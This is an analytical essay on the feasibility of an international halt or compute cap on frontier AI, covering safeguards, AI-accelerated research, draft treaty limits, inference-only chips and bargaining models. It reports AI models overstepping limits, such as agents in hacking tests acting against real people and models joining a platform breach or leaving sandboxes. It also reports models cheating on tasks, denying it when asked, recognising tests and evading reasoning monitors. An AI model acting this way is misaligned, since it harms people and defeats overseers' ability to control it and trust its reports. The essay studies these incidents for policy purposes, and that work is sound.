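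There is decent evidence that safeguards work against ordinary misuse. In June, Anthropic reported that more than 1,000 hours of testing had not produced a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past the safeguards for almost any request, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026). That is an improvement on late 2025, when Scher and colleagues wrote that people found it relatively easy to make frontier models produce forbidden answers. In SecureBio's test, every version of GPT-6.2 Astra with full safeguards refused the dangerous task. However, an early version without the outer layer of classifiers rarely refused, and OpenAI corrected this only after SecureBio reported it. Without outside testers, OpenAI might have released a model with one layer of protection weaker than it believed.

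Safeguards of this kind work only while a company controls the model. Anyone can download an *open-weight* model and remove its restrictions. AISI found that the leading open-weight models now trail closed models in hacking ability by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The British official who commented on Zero Energy expects open-weight models to reach that level of hacking during 2027.

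The choice between a halt and a cap therefore affects how well anyone can contain misuse. A halt that bound every developer would freeze the gap between open and closed models. A cap at the level of today's best closed model, GPT-6.2 Astra, would let open-weight developers catch up, and then anyone could have Astra's abilities without OpenAI's filters. Negotiators who chose the cap because they consider Astra safe would be overlooking that its safety depends partly on OpenAI's safeguards.

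Containing the models themselves has proved harder. The Straits Times' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra* reports that in July, two models OpenAI was testing took part in a breach of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. In August, AISI disclosed that agents in one of its hacking tests had taken sustained action against real people, far beyond their task. *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) identifies the agents as models from Anthropic and OpenAI. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes this as one of several such incidents across the sector. AISI paused its riskiest tests and has since resumed most of its work. Some companies also paused work.

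The operators in these cases were professionals running safety tests, not criminals misusing a product, and they had not intended what the agents did. AISI had also tested five frontier models for cheating on hacking tasks. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five broke the rules and that most would not admit it when asked. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI concluded that it should not rely on isolation alone to contain highly capable models. According to *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company now trains frontier models without live internet access, monitors most of their uses and has teams of its strongest models try to escape.

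Anthropic's results suggest that training can make such behaviour rarer. The company deliberately weakened a *sandbox*, an isolated environment for running programs, and gave its models over 1,800 problems inside it, most of which they could solve only by leaving. Mythos 5 left the sandbox in 39% of cases, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). But Mythos 5.2 also said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested. OpenAI found the same tendency in GPT-6.2 Astra, which in some tests was also better than its predecessor at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. Part of the fall from 39% to 3.1% may therefore be due to models recognising the test.

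A halt would prevent some of these accidents, because companies would stop training and testing stronger models whose behaviour they do not yet know. Others could still happen, because people would keep giving existing models long tasks and internet access. Developers can probably contain most misuse of the models they control, but it is much less certain that they can contain the models' own unwanted actions. Nobody can contain a model whose weights are public.

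### How much AI research the models do

A model that never escapes and never helps a criminal may still help its owner build a more dangerous one. In July, OpenAI rated none of its GPT-5.6 models High for AI self-improvement. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model it released to the public at that level. The 2025 version of OpenAI's framework defined High as roughly equal to giving every researcher at the company a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, and Critical as something closer to full automation.

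METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, investigated from August to October 2026 how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own AI development. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*, it found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused this. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI but considered that figure very uncertain. If both estimates are right, the scores would have risen about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's help.

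In informal polls, Anthropic's employees gave much higher figures, estimating that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because people gave them with little thought and one person's faster work does not speed up the whole company equally. Even the factor of 1.9 may be too high, because the index favours tasks that are easy to check and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, so outsiders cannot check the conclusion properly.

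AI research becomes *recursive self-improvement* when the models it produces keep speeding it up by enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding improvements. Nobody has yet shown this. If AI made research twice as fast and the effect then stayed constant, Anthropic would get two years of progress every year, but the pace would not rise any further. Researchers at Anthropic still direct the work and use the models mainly as assistants. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish takes METR to have concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. METR also thinks it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate the company's research. In the Mythos 5.2 card, Anthropic describes the recent trend as a change of slope, which means steady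 progress at a higher speed.

This is less reassuring than it may seem. METR saw no sign of a major obstacle to progress over the next twelve months, though it had little confidence in that finding. The models have also improved quickly at research. In July, Anthropic wrote that Opus 5 was not close to substituting for its researchers. By November, Mythos 5.2 was solving a clear majority of an internal set of research problems, each representing about a month of academic work. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks that a naive extrapolation puts full self-improvement less than a year away. One year of data from one company is a poor basis for either that forecast or confidence that the acceleration will stop.

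Anthropic's models are close to a threshold the company set for itself, which is met if it observes or expects its models to double the pace of its progress. The Mythos 5.2 card gave an estimate of 1.88, with a 95% interval from 1.62 to 2.28, and when Anthropic refitted the trend 100 times, 32 of the results were 2 or higher. Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold. The day after the release, it announced in a filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models. Ajeya Cotra of METR had already interpreted the evidence as meeting the threshold.

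The best existing models therefore bring dangerous systems closer, at least while their owners are allowed to use them for AI research. Older or weaker general models may not bring them closer, and that claim is easier to defend for systems built to do only one thing.

### Whether narrow systems stay narrow

Advocates of a limit often propose that everyone keep narrow systems, which they consider safe. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler argued that such systems could provide nearly everything people want from AI. He pictured many separate services, each with a bounded task, a limited budget and a deadline. One service might translate documents and another design a circuit, while others tested the results. Together they could match or exceed human ability across the economy without any single system pursuing long-term goals of its own. He thought they could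 even automate AI research, since it too consists of smaller tasks.

This last step is a serious problem for anyone who wants a limit, because a collection of harmless services that does AI research still speeds up the arrival of dangerous systems, and someone could use it to build the kind of agent that Drexler wanted to avoid. The industry has also taken a different path from the one he described. Companies found that one general model, trained on a very broad range of text, could do the work of many specialised language systems. They now sell that model for thousands of uses, each of which may look like a bounded service even though all of them run on the same weights.

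In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the writer Gwern Branwen doubted that tools would remain tools even if developers wanted them to. His economic reason was that a system that only recommends actions has to wait for a person to approve them, so a rival that acts by itself will be faster and cheaper. In stock trading, for example, a program that waits for a human would lose to one that doesn't. His technical reason was that an agent can learn better, because it can choose which data to collect, which experiments to run and how to use its computing power. Both advantages push developers towards agents, even if no developer wants a dangerous system.

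The general models of 2026 fit this prediction well. OpenAI advertises GPT-6 Astra as a system that handles computer tasks by itself, and claims that it can cut an apartment search from six hours to under ten minutes. But the law can override a commercial incentive. Airlines could save money by flying without pilots, but regulators don't let them. The incentive is also weak when users only want a model's output. A biologist who wants the shape of a protein gains little from a protein model that can also carry out tasks. Branwen's argument is therefore a strong reason to expect chatbots to become agents, but a much weaker reason to expect the same of specialised scientific models.

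Aguirre would draw the line at systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence, and accepts systems that are high in only one or two. He would allow a self-driving car that is autonomous and skilled but can only drive, or a broad adviser that is intelligent but doesn't act. In *How to not build AGI* (2025), he separates developments that governments should prohibit, above all a runaway to superintelligence, from existing powerful general systems, which institutions should manage. He wants clear definitions of whatever governments prohibit.

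It is hard to base a crisp rule on Aguirre's three properties, because all of them are matters of degree. Developers can also make a model more autonomous after training, by connecting it to tools and letting it run in a loop with a memory of what it has done. AISI expects that better software of this kind would improve the results on Zero Energy. A model could therefore satisfy Aguirre's rule at release and break it a month later without any new training. GPT-6.2 Astra, which worked for many hours without help and devised its own methods, may well break it already.

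In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" designed without autonomy. One part generates theories that could explain the available data, and the other answers questions by weighing these theories and reports how uncertain each answer is. The system would have no goals in the world and would not learn to please or imitate people. It could still speed up scientific research, and it could guard against other AI systems by blocking any proposed action that it estimates is too likely to cause harm.

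A person could turn a Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking which action would most probably achieve some goal, carrying it out and reporting the result. A short program could automate this. A Scientist AI that understood AI research would also be very useful to anyone building an ordinary agent. No one has yet built a Scientist AI that competes with frontier models. Bengio's design could make accidents less likely, but a government would still need to control what people connect it to.

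What keeps a system narrow therefore matters. If a general model has only been restricted to one task, its owner or a thief can remove the restriction. But if a model has learned only about proteins, running it in a loop or giving it tools won't enable it to plan a cyberattack. An exemption for models with such narrow training would be much harder to abuse as a route to a forbidden general system. These models can still be dangerous, though. *Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery* (2022) describes how a model meant to avoid toxic molecules proposed 40,000 probably toxic ones within six hours after Urbina and colleagues reversed its aim. The medical exemptions that would most reduce the losses from a halt therefore still need safeguards against misuse.

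### When a limit on training is enough

Scher and colleagues say that restricting training while sparing existing models is enough only if none of those models could cause a catastrophe merely by running. If one could, governments would have to control inference as well. They say the same of models that can substantially automate AI development, because such models could find better algorithms and so make up for restrictions on hardware. Writing in 2025, they thought their proposed agreement could still concentrate on training, and they warned that controls on inference would be more invasive.

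Based on the evidence from 2026, the part of the condition about direct catastrophe probably still holds, if catastrophe means something from which humanity could not recover. The margin has shrunk by an unknown amount. A government that also counts a long failure of hospitals or power grids as a catastrophe has less reason for confidence, given what the Astra models did in Zero Energy.

The part about automating AI development has held up much less well. Whether AI "substantially" automates research at Anthropic depends on the meaning of the word, since people still direct the work. But Scher and colleagues were worried about the effect on algorithms, and a near-doubling of progress that comes mostly from AI is the kind of effect they meant. They estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a training run at their proposed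 limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would in two years produce a model that takes 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP today. If AI doubled the speed of algorithmic progress, the yearly factor would be nine, and the same run would match one of about 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP today. This is only an illustration, because METR measured capabilities at one company rather than the efficiency of algorithms, but it shows how quickly a fixed limit could stop restricting what models can do.

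A ban on research towards stronger models, which Scher and colleagues also want, would prevent this if it worked. But it would be harder to enforce than they assumed, since a few researchers with a model like Mythos 5.2 might do what once took a large team. A training limit agreed now would therefore need at least one rule about inference, covering the use of existing models for AI research. Such a rule need not affect ordinary users who want help with letters or spreadsheets.

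The rule would have to cover unreleased models. METR found that the strongest systems behind Anthropic's acceleration were unreleased, and that the company had finished training the latest of them, which METR calls Model 4, in September or October. A halt that exempted all "existing models" would let Anthropic use Model 4 to develop its successor.

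## How a limit could stop new training and leave existing models running

An exemption for existing models therefore needs precise terms. Governments would have to define a forbidden training run and find the chips that could perform one, while existing chatbots kept running on much the same chips. Scher and colleagues have drafted the articles of an agreement that attempts this, with the United States and China as its leading members.

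### The limits on training

Under the draft, the rules for a training run depend on its size.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| New model, up to 10²² FLOP | Needs no report or approval |
| New model, 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs approval from American and Chinese inspectors |
| New model, above 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden without a special exemption |
| Further training of a model that predates the agreement, above 10²³ FLOP | Forbidden without a special exemption |

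Before a training run in the supervised band, a developer would give its code, training data and an estimate of the run's FLOP to the agreement's technical body. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would have to approve the run in writing, and either side could refuse or demand changes. The developer could use only training methods from an approved list. If the unfinished model showed worrying abilities, the technical body could order a pause.

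A run of 10²² FLOP takes about a week on sixteen H100s, the Nvidia AI chip that the draft uses as its unit of computing capacity. Sixteen of them cost around $500,000 in 2025, so a hobbyist is unlikely to cross that threshold by accident.

A separate limit applies to further training of existing models, because 50 to 100 of them had already passed 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025 and developers had published the weights of many. Governments can't prevent people from running those models, but they can prevent anyone from retraining them on a large scale. A company could still use a short training run to correct a chatbot's faults or block a newly discovered jailbreak.

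Companies could also make existing models more capable without further training. The draft's list of frontier methods leaves out anything that doesn't change a model's weights, such as better prompts. Users would benefit, but a model that was below the danger level when the agreement began might later rise above it.

The technical body could exempt safety tests, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other uses that its director judged safe, unless the United States or China objected. Exempt training runs could exceed 10²⁴ FLOP under supervision. Biological models, which have the most to offer during a halt, would depend on this exemption. It might be easier to apply than it looks, because inspectors would see the training data and could tell a model trained only on protein sequences from a general model labelled as medical. They would find it much harder to judge whether the protein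 model could help design a toxin.

### Finding the chips

Governments would struggle to enforce a limit in FLOP without knowing where the chips are. Each country would have 120 days to find every cluster with more computing power or memory than sixteen H100s, move it to a declared site and register its chips, with serial numbers where possible. Countries would update the register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips would still count until inspectors certified their destruction. Three ordinary eight-chip servers in one building would exceed the sixteen-H100 threshold, so some university laboratories would have to move their machines and work on them remotely.

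Smaller clusters could remain where they are because they train slowly. If sixteen H100s take a week to perform 10²² FLOP, they would take almost two years to perform 10²⁴ FLOP.

Scher and colleagues argue that registering only new chips would not be enough, even though old chips will soon be a small share of the total, because the danger comes from the absolute number of chips outside supervision. They also doubt that voluntary registration would reassure anyone, since the United States and China would each assume the other was hiding chips. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips but may be unable to join as a state. The draft suggests that it accept inspections without signing, as it does for its nuclear plants. Countries that stayed outside would face export controls and sanctions and, if those failed, stronger measures to disrupt their work.

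### How high to set the ceiling

The draft sets its ceiling at 10²⁴ FLOP, below the level at which it predicts danger from current algorithms, partly to leave a margin for better ones. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* proposes a ceiling a thousand times higher, at 10²⁷ FLOP, and a limit of 10²⁰ FLOP per second on running a model, roughly the full speed of 100,000 H100s. PauseAI's limit of 10²⁵ FLOP falls between the two ceilings. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil's 2023 draft treaty is also built around a worldwide compute cap and would ban AI systems above an agreed threshold.

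GPT-6 Astra shows how much these numbers differ in practice. The Berkeley statistician William Fithian estimated in an interview with Nautilus that OpenAI trained it on more than 100,000 chips for four to six months. If those chips were as fast as H100s and ran at half their rated speed, training would have taken 5 to 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The true figure is probably higher, because newer chips are faster. Astra is therefore close to Aguirre's ceiling and at least several hundred times above the one that Scher and colleagues propose. Under their agreement, OpenAI could keep selling Astra, but nobody could train another model with that much compute. Under Aguirre's ceiling, rivals might still be able to catch up with it.

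### Why a fixed ceiling wears out

Suppose that better algorithms cut the FLOP needed for a given capability by a factor *r* each year. A capability that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today will take 10²⁴ ÷ rᵗ after *t* years. It reaches 10²², where supervision begins, once rᵗ equals 100:

t = ln 100 ÷ ln r

| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Time from 10²⁴ to 10²² FLOP |
|---|---|
| Threefold | 4.2 years |
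| Sixfold | 2.6 years |
| Ninefold | 2.1 years |
| Sixtyfold | 1.1 years |

Scher and colleagues use the threefold rate. It is based on a 2024 study of language models up to 2023, in which Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months. Their 95% interval of 5 to 14 months gives an answer between 2.8 and 7.8 years. They measured how well models predict text, and dangerous abilities may follow a different trend. The ninefold rate is the earlier illustration of AI doubling the speed of algorithmic progress. The sixfold and sixtyfold rates are assumptions that show how strongly the answer depends on *r*. At sixtyfold, inspectors would barely have completed their first few registers of chips before developers could, without telling anyone, train a model like those forbidden at the start.

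The same progress would mean that inspectors had to worry about smaller clusters. At the threefold rate, work that now needs sixteen H100s would need only one after two and a half years, and eventually an ordinary home computer might be enough. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor home computers and are sure that they should not.

Negotiators could try to keep up by lowering the ceiling every year. The draft lets the technical body's director change it immediately for 30 days, after which the United States and China must both agree to the change. But each reduction would forbid more harmless small models, and eventually the ceiling would be low enough to restrict home computers.

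Progress also comes in jumps. Ho and colleagues estimate that the *transformer*, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. Another jump of that size would shorten the 4.2 years to 2.4, possibly with little warning. An approach different from today's neural networks might need so little compute that no FLOP ceiling would restrain it.

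### Restricting research as well

This is why Scher and colleagues would restrict research, a step they call normally bad but now necessary. A coalition of governments would forbid work on better methods for general models and research that could defeat the inspections. They think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such work, so governments could watch for violations through interviews, whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence gathering. The approved list of training methods would also help, because inspectors who found a developer using an unfamiliar technique would know that someone had done forbidden research.

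The ban probably could not be as narrow as its proponents want. Their definition of frontier methods covers model designs, data selection, training algorithms and ways of splitting work between chips, which is most of what machine-learning researchers study. A method that lowers the cost of training a medical model may do the same for a chatbot. The technical body would have to decide such cases one at a time, often before anyone knew what the method was good for.

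Scher and colleagues accept that an authoritarian government could misuse parts of their plan, as Bostrom fears, but argue that the present course is worse because a company with a superintelligence might leave one to ten people in control of it. They would add safeguards such as joint control by several countries and a narrow legal mandate. Their argument is reasonable for anyone who expects superintelligence soon, but a sceptical party would have to accept surveillance to prevent something it doesn't believe in.

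The ban would also be hard to enforce, because an algorithm can spread as a few pages of text. If enforcement only slowed research, the ceiling would stay effective for longer but would still eventually fail.

### A pause built into the chips

In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and elsewhere published a plan they call a *hardwired pause*, which relies more on hardware. Factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and instead make *inference-only chips*, which run finished models but are impractical for training new ones. The plan assumes that the United States and China both want to pause if each can check that the other is pausing too. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday claim in *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA* (published in English by Mint) that such a pause could last a decade or more.

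The idea relies on chips doing different work in training than in inference. In inference, they run the input through the model's layers to produce the next piece of text, and the weights stay fixed. Training begins with the same pass, but the chips then compare the output with the desired one, work backwards through the layers to calculate how each weight contributed to the error, and adjust all the weights. They repeat this a huge number of times. They must also keep the intermediate results of the first pass in memory until they have finished the calculation.

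Large training runs also need fast connections between chips. As Stratechery's *The Inference Shift* explains, every chip has to share its results with all the others before the next step can begin, so tens of thousands of them must work as one machine. A chatbot's answers don't depend on one another in this way, so separate groups of chips can serve different customers.

A chip for inference also needs less arithmetic capacity. Yuan and Long report in *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* (2026) that the arithmetic units of an ordinary AI chip are more than 90% idle while a model is writing its answer. The work needs a large memory instead. A designer could therefore remove much of the arithmetic capacity, slow the connections between chips or prevent quick changes to the weights without making the chip much slower at writing text. The chip would be less suited to reading long documents,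 since that part of inference uses far more arithmetic.

None of these changes makes training impossible. Training also works backwards through the model's layers, but this step uses largely the same multiplications as inference, so a chip flexible enough to run any model may be able to do some training, though slowly. A stronger version is to build an approved model's weights into the chip's circuits. *Hardwired Distributed Processing Units for Inference* (2026) cites an existing example, the HC1 chip from Taalas, which contains a version of Meta's Llama model. Taalas says the chip produces up to 17,000 tokens (short pieces of text) a second. The model has 8 billion weights, less than 1% of the 10¹² that PauseAI used as its figure for GPT-4. A frontier model would need many such chips, and its owner could not retrain it if someone found a dangerous fault.

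Such chips have been a poor investment until now because new frontier models soon make the model inside out of date. Eichengreen and colleagues expect a pause to remove that drawback. Customers would have good reason to buy a fast, cheap chip for Astra if nothing better than Astra were coming for ten years.

### Replacing the existing chips

Most large AI chips today can both train models and run them. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) lists Google's newest chip and Amazon's Trainium line as suitable for training and inference, while a few products, such as those from Groq and Qualcomm, are meant for inference alone. Amazon's Project Rainier has roughly 500,000 Trainium2 chips, which are used to train Anthropic's Claude models and run them for users. Switching off that cluster would take Claude away from many people, but governments that left it on would need to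 know whether it was being used to train new models.

The hardwired pause would therefore begin with governments registering and inspecting existing chips while factories moved to the new designs. Governments would phase out the old chips later. Fithian thinks they could find nearly all of these chips, because a business that buys $10 million worth of equipment declares it to save tax. This reasoning applies well to companies but not to a military that buys chips in secret. Those who proposed the plan concede in Mint that countries might not sustain the pause without a sufficiently complete count.

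New chips are easier to control because few firms can make the necessary equipment. The most advanced chips require extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the circuits. Only the Dutch company ASML sells them, and it depends on mirrors from the German company Zeiss. Each machine fills 20 trucks and three cargo planes. *AI breakout time* adds that governments can trace a $400 million sale far more easily than a $40,000 one, and that a country building its own machine would first have to develop cutting-edge lasers and optics. Memory is another bottleneck because three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) dominate production of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips use, according to PauseAI's *Building the Pause Button*.

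If China refused to take part, it could probably continue at a slower pace despite these bottlenecks. The Chinese manufacturer SMIC has produced AI chips with older lithography machines, although many of its chips are defective. Fithian accepts that China can build the second-best type of machine, but says it still needs parts from abroad. The bottlenecks also limit only the total number of chips the world makes, since the same machines can print either kind. Inspectors would have to work inside the factories, checking designs and counting the chips produced.

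Eichengreen and colleagues also note that if nobody may train a competing model, the companies that own the approved models become privileged monopolists, which governments would have to regulate. They also favor internationally run "scientific preserves", where researchers could still use training-capable chips for declared and transparent work. A preserve would allow some safety research to continue, but it would also hold a stock of the chips that everyone else had given up.

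### Would it last ten years?

The strongest case for changing the chips is the overhang, the stock of computing power that could be used for training. It grows during a training ban if companies keep buying ordinary AI chips to serve more customers. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models this with two countries, one six months behind the other. When the pause begins, the trailing country would need 12 months to catch up with a leader that had halted. In the model, compute keeps doubling every six months during the pause, so two years later that country could catch up in less than six months.

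A country that discovers cheating then has less time to respond, so it must spend more on monitoring to deter it. In Gan's example, monitoring becomes too expensive after about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to almost 32 months, while doubling it rules the agreement out from the start. Gan assumed most of these inputs, including what each country gains from cooperation, so the dates are not forecasts, but the mechanism does not depend on the exact numbers. This is a weakness of the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, which lets existing chips remain in use partly to make it more acceptable. They admit that some critics will think the breakout time too short, and that dismantling the chips and their supply chain might extend it to a decade or more.

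Inference-only chips would address this by letting companies expand their services while the stock of training hardware shrank. Breakout time might then grow during the pause. The economist Barry Eichengreen and his two co-authors don't claim more than this supports, because they say the decade depends on how quickly training becomes more efficient.

That condition is hard to meet. At the threefold annual rate, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of about 59,000 in ten years. Matching a run as large as Astra's would then take roughly 10²² FLOP, or a week on sixteen H100s.

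Cheating would become hard to detect well before then. *Is a pause enforceable?* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that governments could enforce a pause as long as a forbidden run needs more than about 10,000 H100s, or somewhat more if the cheater hides them well. Suppose a dangerous model would take 500,000 H100s today, in line with the "hundreds of thousands" of chips that Eichengreen and colleagues think necessary to go well beyond Astra. At the threefold yearly rate, the number needed would fall to 10,000 after 3.6 years. For the pause to stay enforceable for ten years by this estimate, the yearly fall would have to slow from a factor of three to about 1.5.

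Research might slow by that much, because researchers test new algorithms by training models and would have far fewer chips for it. In the Nautilus interview, the philosopher Wesley Holliday, a co-author of the plan, points out that AI models couldn't train their successors on inference-only chips, which would block that route to recursive self-improvement. But the models could still think of better algorithms and write the code, and people could test small versions on the remaining training chips. The claim of a decade is plausible only if scarce hardware slows research a great deal or governments also restrict research.

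### Telling inference from training

Under either plan, inspectors would spend years watching chips that can both train models and run them. Some physical differences between the two tasks would help. Training sends heavy traffic between chips after every step, so inspectors could limit the connections between groups of servers to a speed that is enough for chatbots but would make a large training run very slow. They could also measure how hard the chips' arithmetic units are working, since a cluster that is only generating text should leave most of them idle.

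These signs are less clear in modern training. Much of it is now *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts a problem many times and learns from the successful attempts. Producing the attempts is inference. A cheater could run that inference on a cluster that inspectors had approved, or even on inference-only chips, and use a much smaller hidden cluster to adjust the weights. Inspectors could check whether the computation was serving paying customers, but a company could fake the customers.

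The scale of frontier training partly offsets this weakness. A cheater would have to pass off hundreds of thousands of chips as a profitable chatbot service for months or years. Fithian compares this to stealing the Louvre's whole Renaissance collection rather than just the *Mona Lisa*. The comparison will fit less well as algorithms improve.

A simpler rule would remove some of the ambiguity. One option in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, intended as a stopgap, is a temporary pause in which companies must use all their computing power to serve outside customers. Inspectors could then treat any internal use as a violation, including use of unreleased models such as Anthropic's Model 4. However, customers could still use released models for AI research, and safety researchers inside the companies would lose their computing power too.

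Human inspectors could start work before better instruments exist. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes placing American and Chinese inspectors inside the leading companies, with broad physical access and permission to read internal messages and work logs. A hidden training run needs many engineers, and it is hard to stop them from mentioning it over several months. However, Chinese officials would be able to read OpenAI's internal messages, and American officials would be able to read those of Chinese companies. Scher and colleagues try to limit this exposure by logging the inspectors' access to data and forbidding them to take any away, but inspectors could still remember the methods they had understood.

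No one has yet shown how reliably these measures would catch a determined state. Fithian says the verification tools are still in development and will probably take some time to become solid. In his talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Aaron Scher, the draft agreement's first author, acknowledges that some methods may not be feasible. The draft calls for tamper-resistant devices on chips to report how the chips are used, but engineers have not yet fully developed these devices. Until they do, inspectors would need continuous physical access.

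Verification would be easier under a shutdown, as a comment on *Is a pause enforceable?* points out. Any large AI cluster in operation would be suspicious if nobody were allowed to run general models. If chatbots stay, someone could hide an illegitimate cluster among thousands of legitimate ones. Keeping existing models therefore requires more intrusive inspection than shutting them down would.

### Why not limit capability directly?

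A rule against models that can design weapons or run AI research without help would not need to change as algorithms improved. It would allow large models that are harmless and ban small ones that are dangerous. Scher and colleagues say they would prefer this kind of limit.

The limit is set in FLOP because nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before it exists. A developer can state the size of a training run in advance, and inspectors can check that figure by counting chips and hours. A capability test, like the checkpoints used in pacing, comes after the dangerous model exists, and the model may recognise that it is being tested. Rivals would also argue about the results.

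A rule that combines FLOP thresholds with model testing would reduce these problems. In the draft agreement, FLOP determine which training runs need supervision. The technical body then tests the supervised models and can lower the ceiling if small ones are unexpectedly capable. This gives some warning that algorithms have improved, but only if the first unexpectedly capable model is not already dangerous.

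Capability is also the better basis for rules about models that already exist. Testers can examine Mythos 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra now, so no one has to predict what they will be able to do. The size of their training runs is little help in deciding whether companies should be free to use them for AI research.

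## What each party would accept

Even if governments could enforce a limit, they would still have to want it. A party's attitude depends on how dangerous it thinks the permitted systems are and on what it expects to happen if the talks fail. A far-danger party that is frightened enough of the strongest systems may give up even lesser ones to prevent a race.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, suggests that one could treat the most important states as rational actors and assign numbers to their beliefs about AI's risks and benefits, though his own analysis is qualitative. Nobody knows the right numbers, but even invented ones help show which beliefs matter most.

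### From beliefs to a range of agreement

The basic idea comes from the study of war. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) describes two states dividing $100. Either can go to war, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking everything. War is therefore worth 0.5 × $100 − $20 = $30 to each state, and both prefer any split that gives each more than $30. These splits are the range of agreement. In Fearon's basic model the range always exists, because fighting destroys value that the two sides could have shared.

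For AI, suppose that an option brings a benefit *b* and that a party believes it will cause a catastrophe with probability *p*. If a catastrophe costs *K*, the option is worth

V = b − pK

The party should accept a limit if V is higher for the limit than for the no-agreement outcome, here a continued race. In other words, the expected harm it avoids must exceed the benefit it gives up:

K × (p of the race − p of the limit) > b of the race − b of the limit

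There can be no limit on frontier AI that every party would prefer to a race. In Fearon's model of war, there is always a range of settlements that both sides prefer to fighting, because war wastes money whoever wins. But a party that expects an AI race to go well does not think of the race as a waste.

What a country gains by winning an AI race depends on what it could do with its lead. In an essay in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Fearon argues that AGI would not let a country safely disarm a well-prepared nuclear rival. If he is right, winning is worth less than many people suppose, and a country would give up less by accepting a limit. But Karl Mueller, another contributor to the volume, points out that leaders act on their beliefs about AGI, even if those beliefs are wrong.

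### A worked example

The numbers below are hypothetical. Party A is a near-danger party, B is a far-danger party and C is a sceptic. They agree on the benefits and on the harm from a catastrophe, set at 1,000, but disagree about the risks.

| Option | Benefit | A's believed risk | Value to A | B's believed risk | Value to B | C's believed risk | Value to C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0% | 0 |
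| Halt | 30 | 2% | 10 | 0% | 30 | 0% | 30 |
| Higher cap | 50 | 10% | −50 | 1% | 40 | 0% | 50 |
| Race | 100 | 40% | −300 | 15% | −50 | 2% | 80 |

A and B both prefer every limit to a race. B would accept even a shutdown, although it thinks existing models are perfectly safe. C accepts none of the limits because it values the race at 80 and the best limit at 50. A and B could therefore agree on any of the three limits, but if C's consent is necessary, no limit is acceptable to all the parties.

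*The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950) gives a way to predict which limit A and B would choose. Nash measured each party's gain over what it would get if talks failed, and showed that a few assumptions single out the option with the largest *product* of the two gains. He assumed, among other things, that the parties never settle for an option if another is better for both, that they gain equally if their positions are symmetrical, and that removing options they would not have chosen does not change their choice.

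| Limit | A's gain over a race | B's gain over a race | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | 300 | 50 | 15,000 |
| Halt | 310 | 80 | 24,800 |
| Higher cap | 250 | 90 | 22,500 |

The solution is the halt, although B prefers the higher cap. The solution maximises the product of the two parties' gains, so it favours the party that would lose the larger share of its gain by giving way. That party is A, which would lose 19% of its gain by accepting the cap, while B loses only 11% by accepting the halt.

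Both parties prefer a halt to a shutdown, so a shutdown has no chance. Nash's bargaining model assumes that adding an option the parties would not choose does not change the outcome. Under that assumption, campaigners could not make a halt more likely by demanding a shutdown first. Real negotiators may be swayed by such a demand.

### Where B's leverage comes from

Suppose B thinks a race carries an 8% risk instead of 15%. The race is then worth 20 to B rather than −50, and B rejects a shutdown. It gains only 10 from the halt and 20 from the higher cap. The products of the two parties' gains are 3,100 for the halt and 5,000 for the cap, so the solution moves to the cap. B would now lose half of its gain by accepting the halt instead.

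When B puts the chance of catastrophe in a race at 5%, it values the race at 50, more than any of the limits, and accepts none of them without compensation. Its view of lesser systems is the same as before.

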